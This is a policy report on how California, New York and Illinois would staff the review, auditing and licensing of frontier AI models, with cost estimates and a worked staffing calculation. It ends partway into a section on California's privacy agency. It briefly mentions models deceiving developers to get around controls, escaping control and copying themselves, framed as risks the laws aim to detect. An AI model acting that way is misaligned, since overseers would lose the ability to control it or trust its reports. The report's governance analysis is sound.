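# Can US States Staff the Audit and Licensing of Frontier AI Models?

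## What frontier AI laws ask state agencies to do

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer. In practice, these are the biggest models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models since 2025, and in September 2026 California added two laws on private AI auditors. These laws assign most of the work to developers, who must write and publish safety plans and report serious incidents. But someone in state government has to receive those reports, understand them, and know what to do when one is alarming. Whether states can hire and keep people able to do that depends a lot on which tasks the laws assign to them.

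Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three frontier laws share one regulatory template. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The laws target "catastrophic risk," meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, because a model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped its developer's control.

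### Four jobs that need different people

The basic job is document review, which means registering developers and reading the safety frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports they file. Lawyers and compliance analysts can do most of it if they have a security specialist available to consult. For example, if a developer reports that someone stole a model's weights (its trained numerical parameters) and that people were hurt as a result, the reviewer has to work out quickly whether the report is complete and whether the attorney general should see it.

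Auditor oversight means setting standards for private auditors, approving them, checking their work and removing the bad ones. The agency needs staff who know auditing, conflict-of-interest law and enough machine learning engineering to tell a good test from a poor one. If a firm seeking state approval proposes to measure bioweapons risk with a multiple-choice biology quiz, someone at the agency needs to know whether a model's high score predicts that it can give real help in a laboratory.

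In direct examination, state employees test a model or inspect a developer's safety practices themselves. This requires machine learning engineers who can draw out everything a model can do, security researchers who can attack its safeguards, and biologists who can judge whether its advice would work. For example, they might check whether an unreleased model can guide a non-expert through growing a dangerous pathogen, first with its safeguards on and then with them off.

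Licensing requires the state's permission before an activity may begin or continue. A state could license the model, the developer or the auditor, and its staffing needs depend heavily on which it chooses. Licensing an auditor mostly means checking credentials and conduct. Licensing a model would require all the skills of direct examination, along with lawyers, because the agency would have to be able to block the release of a finished product by a legal deadline and defend its reasons in court.

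### California: a regulator proposed, then a lighter law

California's legislature first considered a much bigger plan than the one it ended up with. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have created a dedicated regulator inside the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which houses the state's technology department. *SB 1047*, a June 2024 staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a Frontier Model Division working under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The Division would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, advised the attorney general on violations, accredited auditors and charged fees to cover its costs. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. Amendments in August 2024 removed the Division but kept the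 Board, and Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill.

The successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. In California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written shortly before the bill passed, committee staff called it "a very light-touch approach" and listed the concessions its sponsors had made. The final bill dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed a proposed power for the attorney general to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

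The main remaining job is document review, most of which falls to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency. OES must run a channel for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, and must review every report a developer files. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large frontier developers also send OES confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. From January 1, 2027, OES must send the legislature and governor an anonymized annual report on incidents.

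Other California agencies have smaller duties. The attorney general receives whistleblower reports and, starting January 1, 2027, must summarize them annually. From the same date, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" still fit the technology. Once the legislature provides funding, the Government Operations Agency must convene a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

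SB 53's omissions matter just as much for staffing. Developers publish their safety frameworks on their own websites, and the law lists topics to cover but sets no standard for the content. OES has no stated duty to judge the quality of a framework.

Even so, some document review requires technical expertise. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, which a non-specialist can recognize. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A lawyer could check that a report of such an incident contains the right fields, but deciding whether it describes a dangerous model or a software fault takes someone who understands how these systems behave.

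### New York: an office inside the financial regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original law's obligations were broad and not specific enough. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027. They bring the law close to California's, but put one office in charge of nearly everything.

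New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amendments, places that office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's banking and insurance regulator. The office must:

- run an incident reporting channel and review every report from a developer, who has 72 hours to file;
- receive the summaries of internal-use risk every three months, and restrict who may read them;
- collect a disclosure statement from each large frontier developer, renewed every two years;
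- report annually to the governor and legislature from January 1, 2028.

DFS also has to divide the cost of running the law among the large frontier developers. This charge, called an industry assessment, means New York doesn't have to pay for staff from the general tax money that also funds schools and hospitals. The attorney general brings the lawsuits, which can lead to penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

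The office can also write regulations, while California's OES can do so only for a narrow purpose. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that this power belongs to the new office itself. Drafting a rule on what an incident report should contain is more technical work than reading the reports.

New York named its office the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), and by early October 2026 it had a registration portal open to developers. The Paypers also reports that a research center has launched at Binghamton University, a state university, with $55 million in donations and capital. The center will evaluate the safety and security of advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks that companies submit. This is the closest any of the three states has come to examining models directly, but the center's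 researchers work for a university, and the RAISE Act's transparency, reporting and disclosure rules do not require developers to hand over a model for testing.

### Illinois: audits without a state gatekeeper

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Illinois was the third state with a frontier law and the first to require an outside audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits start a year later.

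The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, splits the work between the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS). Both must review incident reports, which developers must file within 72 hours. IEMA-OHS also collects annual disclosure statements starting January 1, 2027, publishes a list of the companies that have filed, and charges each company its share of the law's running costs. It must report to the General Assembly annually, with the first report due by January 1, 2029.

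From January 1, 2028, Illinois requires each large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's framework and transparency rules. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. No Illinois agency approves auditors beforehand or keeps a list from which it could remove weak ones. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to get the required audit, so a dispute about an auditor's competence would probably reach the state only after the audit.

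State staff will also see less than the auditor does. The developer must send a redacted copy of the audit report to IEMA-OHS and the attorney general within 30 days, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. A reviewer could therefore have to judge an audit without seeing the technical evidence, which would limit how much expertise the agency can use.

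The volume of routine filings looks small in all three states. If ten companies counted as large frontier developers, each state's agency would receive about forty internal-use risk summaries a year on the default schedule. Incident reports are harder to plan for, because an agency would need far more staff in a year with many serious incidents than in a quiet one.

### California's two auditor laws

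On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which return California to auditor oversight in a different way. Both assign the work to GovOps, as SB 1047 would have.

SB 813 has GovOps designate private auditors as independent verification organizations (IVOs), bodies qualified to assess the risks of AI systems. By January 1, 2028, the agency must write application requirements, approval criteria and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. The enacted wording, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the agency to weigh an applicant's technical staff, independence and methods for assessing risk, which it can't do well without staff who have run evaluations.

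Legislators first put the attorney general in charge of this work, then a new AI standards and safety commission, and finally GovOps, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In one draft, the commission would have provided AI technical expertise and charged fees to applicants and designated IVOs. The enacted SB 813 includes neither the commission nor the fees.

AB 1405 adds a public registry of AI auditors, which GovOps must open by January 1, 2029. From that date, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered AI audit must be registered. A covered audit examines the internal controls or processes that a company needs to comply with state law. GovOps sets annual registration fees, can investigate complaints, and can remove an auditor or refer the case to the attorney general, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). If the auditor is a licensed accountant,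 the California Board of Accountancy investigates instead. The fees go into a dedicated fund, but GovOps can spend the money only after the legislature appropriates it.

Neither law forces an AI company to undergo an audit. SB 813 expressly bars making an audit a condition of developing or deploying a model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told CIO Dive that she sees the framework as a first step toward a system with more required or expected audits. If she's right, GovOps will need its experts before the demand for audits arrives. The deadlines are already poorly aligned, since Illinois developers must start hiring auditors in January 2028, the same month California's criteria are due and a year before the registry has to exist.

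Virginia also has a law of this type, HB 797, which the governor approved in April 2026. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) lists it as effective from July 1.

| Law | Main dates | Document review | Auditor oversight | Direct examination | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force January 2026; first annual reports due January 1, 2027 | OES; attorney general for whistleblower reports | None | None | None |
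| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | DIGIT, within DFS | None | None in the act; a public university center will evaluate systems | None; large developers must register |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | IEMA-OHS and attorney general | No agency admits or removes auditors | None | None; large developers must register |
| California SB 813 | Criteria due January 1, 2028 | Annual reports from IVOs, to GovOps | GovOps | None | None; IVO status is optional |
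| California AB 1405 | Registry due January 1, 2029 | Auditors' registration details, to GovOps | GovOps; Board of Accountancy for accountants | None | Auditors must register before covered audits |

### No state licenses a frontier model

California, New York and Illinois do not require a license for a frontier model. Illinois was only the third state to adopt a comprehensive frontier law, so other states are very unlikely to require a license.

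The New York and Illinois disclosure rules set up a registration system for developers. In both states, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. This requirement resembles licensing, but neither law lets the agency refuse a filing because a model seems unsafe. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and the agency can ask for more information. A compliance analyst can handle this work. In Illinois, the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

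AB 1405 comes closer to licensing because it bars unregistered auditors from a market. The state will in effect be licensing auditors if GovOps screens applicants for competence before registering them, but it will only be keeping a directory if GovOps registers anyone who completes the form and pays.

SB 1047 would have gone further than any of this, although the committee said in its analysis that the bill did not create a state licensing regime. Requiring a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release would have let private auditors decide whether a model could be released, while the state chose which auditors could make that decision.

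### How an agency gets the staff

SB 813 and SB 315 set no headcount, and the RAISE Act defines its office in one sentence. After a law passes, the responsible agency has to turn each duty into jobs through the ordinary civil service process, which has four main steps.

Hiring begins with an authorized position, a job that the budget allows the agency to fill. The agency usually has to request the position, explain the workload, and wait for the governor and legislature to agree. Once approved, the position exists even if nobody holds it, so a budget can list ten AI specialist positions at an agency that employs four specialists. The vacancy rate is the share of authorized positions that are empty.

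The agency then assigns the position to a classification, the civil service category that sets its duties, entry requirements and pay range. States wrote most of their classifications for occupations such as attorney, auditor or information technology specialist. A job testing language models for dangerous biological knowledge doesn't fit neatly into any of them. The agency can use the closest existing classification or ask the state's personnel authority to create a new one, which takes time.

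The next step is an examination, because the constitutions of California and New York both base civil service hiring on merit, judged by competitive examination. This can be a written test or a scored questionnaire about training and experience. Candidates who pass go onto a ranked list, and the agency generally has to choose from near the top.

In the last step, the agency appoints a candidate, who serves a probationary period before the job becomes permanent. Some posts require no examination, mainly senior jobs that a governor or agency head fills directly. An agency can therefore have a well-known director in place long before it hires other staff.

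### Whether federal law will override the states

This work could shrink or disappear if federal law preempted, or displaced, the state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by a vote of 99 to 1. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft legislation that would preempt them. An executive order can't overturn a state statute by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order.

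States have continued to regulate frontier AI. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) quotes Pritzker as saying, when he signed SB 315, that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling. Newsom was still urging the federal government to write national rules when he signed the auditor bills in September. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI said the same day that it would prefer independent technical assessments to be a federal requirement. By early October 2026, New York was preparing to enforce its law on schedule. Preemption is therefore a real risk for anyone considering one of these jobs, but not a good reason for an agency to delay hiring.

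A federal law could also take over some of the states' work without overriding state law. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead of their own, though New York would still receive a copy of each report and its staff would still have to review it. Illinois goes further by requiring IEMA-OHS to designate federal rules that match the state's own. A developer that follows those rules is treated as complying with the Illinois act to the extent that it meets them. To qualify, the federal rules must include independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's, which goes well beyond the voluntary arrangements that most American AI companies work under now.

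## Estimates of the staff and money required

Published estimates of the staff needed to oversee frontier AI range from eight people to about two thousand, mostly because they cover different jobs. California's Department of Justice wanted eight people to handle incident reports and take violators to court. Academic researchers reached the estimate of about two thousand by asking how many auditors a government would employ if it watched AI as closely as it watches security at nuclear power plants.

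Researchers tend to take the size of another regulator and scale it to AI. Agencies estimate what a bill would cost them and report that to the legislature. Both methods have serious flaws, so it also helps to make an estimate from the number of models to examine and the time each examination takes.

### Scaling from other regulators

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied auditing in nine high-risk industries, nearly all of them through their American regulators, to work out who should audit advanced AI and how many staff a government would need. They found that officials do more of the auditing themselves when an accident could badly hurt outsiders, nobody understands the risks well, the information is sensitive, or a company's claims are expensive to check. In aviation, federal staff write the rules, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices,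 private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors.

For example, the researchers used medical device regulation to estimate the staff required. The device center at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 1,887 full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one person employed full time for a year. The researchers estimated that 64% of them, or 1,207, worked in the office that evaluates products. They divided 1,207 by the device industry's revenue of about $185 billion to get 6.5 FTE per billion dollars, then multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for the American advanced AI industry in 2024. The result was about 160 people, which they published as a range of 100 to 200.

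The table gives the same calculation for six of the industries. The last column applies those ratios to an AI industry with $100 billion in revenue, a round number chosen for illustration because AI revenue has grown a great deal since 2024.

| What the regulator oversees | Staff counted | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Published range for AI at $25 billion | Same ratio at $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
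| Nuclear plant cybersecurity | 36 | 66.67 | 1,250–2,000 | about 6,700 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 28.92 | 600–900 | about 2,900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 11 | 13.58 | 250–400 | about 1,400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 6.54 | 100–200 | about 650 |
| Radio devices | 8 | 0.24 | under 30 | about 24 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.19 | under 30 | about 19 |

Stein and colleagues concluded that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI stays as risky and as concentrated in a few companies as they think it may be. In aviation and medical devices, technical staff make up 70% to 90% of the total. At that share, even the smallest estimate for direct examination would mean between 70 and 180 technical experts.

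The cases in which officials mainly supervise private firms appear to need far fewer staff, at under 30 people, but this is partly because of who was counted. The accounting figure includes only two people at the Securities and Exchange Commission, who handle board appointments and budget approval for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It excludes the board's own staff, who inspect the audit firms. A state that wanted to oversee AI auditors would also have to hire the equivalent of those inspectors, unless it set up a separate body to do the work.

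### Why the nuclear figure can't bear much weight

The top of the range depends on a few choices that the researchers could easily have made differently. Only 12 of the 36 nuclear staff they count support the cybersecurity program. They assign another 12 to the fitness-for-duty program, which covers things like drug testing for plant workers, and 12 to force-on-force inspections, which are mock armed attacks on a plant. These numbers assume that the agency divides its staff evenly among the listed duties.

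The paper then divides the 36 staff by $0.36 billion, an estimate of the American market for nuclear plant cybersecurity. The result is 100 staff per billion dollars, not the 66.67 in its table. At 100 per billion, the estimate for AI would be 2,500 people, well above the published range.

The bigger problem is using the cybersecurity market at all. For AI, the researchers used the whole industry's revenue, and the equivalent for nuclear power would be electricity sales. If American nuclear plants sell $30 billion of electricity a year (an assumed round number), the ratio drops to 1.2 staff per billion dollars and the AI estimate to 30 people. The same 36 officials can therefore produce an estimate of 30 or 2,500 staff for an AI regulator, depending on which market is used. The power grid estimate has the same problem.

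The estimates for aviation and medical devices are more reliable because their revenue figures cover the products that officials examine, but the staff counts are still rough. For aviation, the researchers assumed that a third of the Federal Aviation Administration's flight standards staff work on certification, inspection and enforcement, because the agency lists this work as one of three responsibilities. They then subtracted a fifth of that group to exclude enforcement.

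### Counting models instead of dollars

Even with a perfect count, revenue would be a poor measure of an examiner's workload. If a developer sells four times as many subscriptions to the same model, its revenue quadruples, but examiners have no more models to test. Stein and colleagues call their estimate a first, simplistic one and acknowledge that the size of the AI industry doesn't necessarily track the demand for audits. Revenue still has some relevance, since a richer industry probably has more developers, more products and more people exposed to a failure.

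Revenue is a particularly bad measure of how many staff a state needs. People in Albany and Sacramento use the same model, so if New York and California both examined it, each would need nearly a full team. If a state's share of the national headcount matched its share of revenue, it would be badly short of people.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing system in which a company couldn't release a frontier model until a regulator had accepted experiments showing that it was safe. One reason it gives for optimism is that few models would need approval, because the most capable ones already cost over $100 million to train in 2024 and most firms can't spend that much. On this view, a regulator examining ten or twenty models a year could be far smaller than one overseeing the whole medical device industry.

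Staffing estimates should count models, but even a few models could require a large staff. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator authorize each large training run, monitor it, agree with the developer on safety requirements and experiments, check the results, and keep monitoring the model after release. One model could occupy a team for most of a year. Stein and colleagues found that officials tend to do more of the auditing themselves in concentrated industries. Having few developers therefore reduces the number of examinations, but the state may do more of the work in each one.

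### What agencies told California's legislature

California publishes the most detailed cost estimates for the frontier laws and for proposals to go beyond them. A bill that costs money must pass an appropriations committee in each house. Agencies tell the committee what they expect to spend, and the committee's staff publish a summary. Expensive bills go onto a "suspense file," which the committee later decides on in a single hearing. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists SB 813 as passing and two other AI bills, on critical infrastructure and on AI agents, as held in committee.

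#### SB 53: eight people for reports and enforcement

The clearest figure is for SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for eight positions in its Consumer Protection Section and for outside consultants. The department said it couldn't cover the cost from its existing budget.

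The eight positions were for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, which fits the work of document review and enforcement. None was for someone who tests AI models, although an IT specialist or a consultant might know how.

But the department based its estimate on the July 2025 version of the bill, which still required outside audits and sent incident reports to the attorney general instead of the Office of Emergency Services. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what the Department of Justice spends now. It is more useful as a guide to what document review and enforcement would cost one state, whichever agency does them.

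The same analysis includes a $2.5 million estimate from GovOps for planning the CalCompute cluster. GovOps couldn't break that figure down, but it expected to use contractors because the bill left little time. It may need them for the auditor laws too, since those laws also have deadlines and give it more specialized work.

#### AB 1405: a registry that costs more than enforcement

GovOps gave a much higher estimate for the auditor registry in AB 1405, at $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The costs include building an enrollment and reporting website, running the program, managing data, handling complaints and coordinating enforcement. GovOps did not say how many positions the work would require.

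This figure looks high at first. It is at least two and a half times what the Department of Justice wanted for reviewing safety incidents and suing AI companies, even though the version priced only involved collecting from auditors their contact details, certifications, a description of up to 200 words, and an operating procedure with evidence for its claims.

GovOps's estimate makes more sense if the agency expected to supervise auditors seriously, since a website with a complaints inbox should cost far less. Stein and colleagues counted 30 people at the Securities and Exchange Commission who register and examine credit rating agencies. At $250,000 each, the rate from the SB 53 estimate, they would cost $7.5 million, which is in the middle of GovOps's range.

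Fees probably can't cover the whole cost in the early years. If 50 auditors registered, which is just an assumption, each would have to pay between $100,000 and $200,000 a year to cover GovOps's estimated cost. A big accounting firm could afford that, but a small nonprofit that specializes in testing models for biological risk might not register. GovOps would then need general tax money or have to do less oversight.

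#### SB 813: a price for a different bill

The May 2025 version of SB 813 gave the attorney general the job of designating private bodies as independent verification organizations. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the cost to the Department of Justice as unknown but potentially significant.

By January 2026, the bill no longer gave the Department of Justice that job and required GovOps to set up a commission instead. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026), in *SB 813*, still repeated the old estimate for the department, including the old name for the private bodies, so senators had no estimate of the new commission's cost when they voted.

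The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a larger July version of the bill, with a seven-member commission that would have written minimum and advanced standards for AI systems and reviewed both at least once a year. This work would have required a permanent technical staff. Amendments on August 24 removed both the commission and the state-written standards, a change the software industry group BSA welcomed in a letter.

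The Assembly's appropriations committee had approved the bill eleven days earlier. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows no later vote by a fiscal committee, so neither of these committees voted on the version that became law. The enacted text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, contains no appropriation, so GovOps will have to ask for its staff through the ordinary budget, in time for its January 2028 deadline.

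It seems reasonable to guess that GovOps would need a team about the size of the one in the SB 53 estimate, at around $2 million a year, while it writes its criteria. The team would need evaluators and audit specialists in place of some of the attorneys. The cost after 2028 depends mostly on how many organizations apply and how carefully GovOps checks them.

#### The ballot measure: a full regulator

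The highest official figure is for a proposed ballot measure to create a California AI Safety Commission, which would have had much broader powers than any of the enacted laws grant. The commission would have reviewed companies' protection plans each year and could have revoked their certification, which amounts to licensing developers. It could also have delayed some expansions of a system's capabilities, issued emergency orders, carried out audits and certified independent evaluators.

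The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the legislature on budgets, and the state's Director of Finance reviewed the measure in a joint letter in January and expected costs "in the tens of millions of dollars annually." They did not estimate how many staff the commission would need, and they warned that the total cost would depend on how many companies it covered, how it used its powers and whether courts upheld the measure. California had no such commission as of early October 2026.

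The commission would have resembled the regulator that SB 1047 proposed in 2024, but with more direct control over developers. To fund the commission, the measure allowed yearly assessments on companies of up to 0.5% of their California revenue. Raising $30 million at the maximum rate would require the companies to have $6 billion in combined California revenue. The state could also lend the commission up to $10 million from its General Fund, at interest, to get it started.

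| Proposal | Job behind the estimate | Positions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Document review and enforcement by the Department of Justice | 8, plus consultants | $2 million |
| AB 1405, July 2025 version | Registering auditors and handling complaints | Not stated | $5–10 million |
| SB 813, May 2025 version | Designating private certifying bodies | Not stated | "Unknown, potentially significant" |
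| Proposed ballot measure | Licensing developers, direct examination and auditor oversight | Not stated | Tens of millions of dollars |

### How far to trust the agencies' figures

Only the SB 53 estimate allows a calculation of the cost per position, meaning one year of salary, benefits, equipment and overhead for one job. Dividing the $2 million by eight positions gives $250,000, but the true figure is a bit lower because the $2 million also covers consultants. If consultants received $200,000 to $400,000, each position would cost between $200,000 and $225,000.

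That average covers attorneys and secretaries, so it probably understates the cost of an experienced AI engineer. A budget of $20 million to $40 million would pay for 80 to 160 people at $250,000 each. That is close to the 100 to 200 people that Stein and colleagues estimated from medical devices, but both figures are rough, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

Agencies have reasons to give high estimates. An agency can usually accept less than it asked for, but if it asks for too little, it may have to do the new work with its existing staff. A high estimate also makes a bill harder to get off the suspense file, which gives an agency that dislikes the bill an easy way to hurt it. A wide range with no staffing breakdown, like the one GovOps gave for AB 1405, is hard for legislators to challenge.

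Estimates can also be too low. An agency estimates only the cost of its own work. The SB 53 analysis lists whistleblower enforcement by the Labor Commissioner as an unknown but potentially significant cost, and says the courts would face extra costs too. A big lawsuit against an AI company could occupy several attorneys for years, which nobody can budget for in advance. Agencies may also assume they can hire experts at ordinary state salaries. If they can't, they will either pay consultants more or leave jobs empty, which makes a program appear to cost less than it would with a full staff.

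The most important source of error is probably that legislators change bills faster than the estimates are updated. The figures for SB 53 and AB 1405 are both for earlier versions of the bills, and the one for SB 813 was for work that the bill had already taken away from the agency.

### A worked example for direct examination

A state that wanted to examine every major frontier model itself could estimate the staff it would need by multiplying the number of developers by the number of major models each releases in a year and by the person-weeks each examination takes. It would then divide the result by the number of weeks one person works in a year.

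The amount of work in an examination is the hardest part to pin down. Stein and colleagues got estimates in early 2024 from 11 experts: three from AI companies, three from government teams that audit AI, three from nonprofits that do the same, and two from universities. The experts estimated the effort for each part of auditing one model, both at the time and one to three years later if the risks turned out to be high. The later estimates apply to 2026, and they include:

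- 10 to 100 people for a month to have specialists probe the model for dangerous knowledge, such as help with biological weapons;
- 10 to 100 people for a month to test for things like deception and the ability to copy itself without human help;
- 3 to 20 people for a month to judge the evidence;
- 2 to 5 people for a month to manage the project;
- 3 to 8 person-weeks for standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

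These add up to about 111 person-weeks at the low end and 983 at the high end. That excludes studies of how people use the model and how it affects society, which the experts put at another 10 to 100 people for a month each. The state frontier laws target catastrophic risk, so an examiner could reasonably leave those studies out.

A middle case can start from the same researchers' expectation that examining a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. It assumes four threats, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named in a June 2026 essay that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If each threat takes a dozen people one month, testing takes 48 person-months. Adding 12 for judging the evidence and managing the work gives 60 person-months,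 or 260 person-weeks.

The numbers of developers and models below are assumptions, as is the 44-week working year, which leaves time for holidays, leave and training. The cost uses the $250,000 figure from SB 53.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered (assumed) | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Major models per developer per year (assumed) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Examinations per year | 10 | 24 | 40 |
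| Person-weeks per examination | 111 | 260 | 983 |
| Total person-weeks per year | 1,110 | 6,240 | 39,320 |
| Staff needed at 44 weeks each | 25 | 142 | 894 |
| Cost per year at $250,000 each | $6 million | $35 million | $223 million |

The high case is about 36 times the low one because it assumes four times as many examinations and nearly nine times as much work per examination. So a state planning to examine models would learn more from running two or three trial examinations and recording the hours than from forecasting the number of developers.

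The low case probably understates the work required. It takes the bottom of every range, and its 25 people would have to include biologists, security researchers and machine learning engineers. The high case requires 894 people, more than any state could plausibly hire for this work. If that much effort is needed, direct examination by one state isn't feasible, whatever the budget.

Averages also understate the staff needed in busy months. In the middle case, each examination uses 60 people for a month, so a staff of 142 can handle two at once. If three developers release models in the same month, one has to wait or the state has to do a worse job. Waiting is especially awkward under a licensing system because the developer can't release its product in the meantime. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping some spare capacity, or a pool of approved outside experts the government can call in quickly.

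States could make this much cheaper by dividing the work. A state that covered a single threat would need a quarter of the middle case's staff, or about 35 people. Four states could then cover all four threats, if each trusted the others' results and developers gave all of them access. The state frontier laws don't currently set up such an arrangement.

Document review needs far fewer people. The same experts thought one person could judge the evidence in a governance audit in one to two weeks. If ten developers each had one safety framework and four risk summaries to review a year, the 50 documents would take 50 to 100 person-weeks at that rate, or one to two full-time reviewers. Incident reports, legal work and IT would add to this, so the eight positions in the SB 53 estimate look reasonable.

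### Tests go out of date

All these numbers assume that the examiners already have good tests. The experts who gave Stein and colleagues their estimates said a lot depends on this, and that setting up a new kind of evaluation and interpreting its results can take much longer than running a familiar one. An agency would normally expect its second examination to cost less than its first because it can reuse what it built.

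Fast progress reduces that saving. *Certified Safe* gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. A leading model from before 2020 scored 32%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. By 2024, the best model scored 90%, about level with human experts in their own fields, so the exam could no longer distinguish between strong models. A test for dangerous abilities can become outdated in the same way. Once every new model passes it, the examiner learns nothing from another pass and needs a harder test.

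No one has a reliable estimate of how much labor rebuilding tests adds. If it took half as much work as running them, the middle case would rise from 142 people to 213. A state could avoid some of this work by borrowing tests from national institutes or nonprofits, but it would still need someone who could tell when a borrowed test had stopped working. An agency that oversees private auditors would need the same expertise, because the methods it approves in 2028 may no longer work in 2030.

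Licensing makes old tests more dangerous, because passing them would be the legal basis for releasing a model. *Certified Safe* lists creating reliable experiments among the main obstacles to its plan, and it urges agencies and companies to improve evaluation methods well before anyone adopts a licensing system.

### How much of the work AI could do

AI tools could reduce the staff a state needs, but the work that is easiest to automate already takes little staff time. Software can run a benchmark with little human help, and in the experts' estimates, benchmarks take only 3 of the 111 person-weeks in the low case and 8 of the 983 in the high case. Automating them completely would save less than 3% of the labor.

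Any large savings would have to come from the specialist testing. AI agents can try thousands of ways around a model's safeguards and write much of the code for a new test. If they did half of the testing in the middle case, and people still did all of the judging and management, the work per examination would fall from 60 person-months to 36, and the staff from 142 to 85.

That would help a lot, but the actual benefit may be smaller. Automated testing produces far more results, and people have to decide which ones matter. An AI tool can report that it got a model to produce instructions for growing a pathogen, but a biologist still has to judge whether they would work. The most capable testing tools are also likely to come from the companies under examination, a conflict of interest that a regulator can't ignore. And the same tools help developers build models faster. If developers released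 twice as many major models a year, the staff of 85 would have to grow to 170, more than the state needed before it automated anything.

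## How the California Privacy Protection Agency built its staff

California has already built one technical regulator from nothing. In November 2020, voters passed Proposition 24, which strengthened the state's consumer privacy law and created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), now also called CalPrivacy. The agency writes rules under that law, investigates companies and fines them. It also enforces the Delete Act, which requires data brokers (companies that sell personal information about people they don't deal with directly) to register with the state and delete people's data on request.

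The CPPA's history is probably the best guide to how staffing for frontier AI oversight would go in California. The agency hires through the same civil service as the California agencies with AI duties, and it needs some of the same skills. It filled its enforcement attorney jobs and kept most of its senior managers, but its technical staff grew more slowly than its legal staff. It didn't begin a formal audit of any company until July 2026, five years and eight months after voters approved its creation.

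### From ballot measure to first audit

When the CPPA's board met in June 2021, seven months after the vote, its members were still introducing themselves. Philip Laird, a lawyer from another state agency, briefed them on California's open-meeting law (CPPA, 2021). He later became the CPPA's general counsel.

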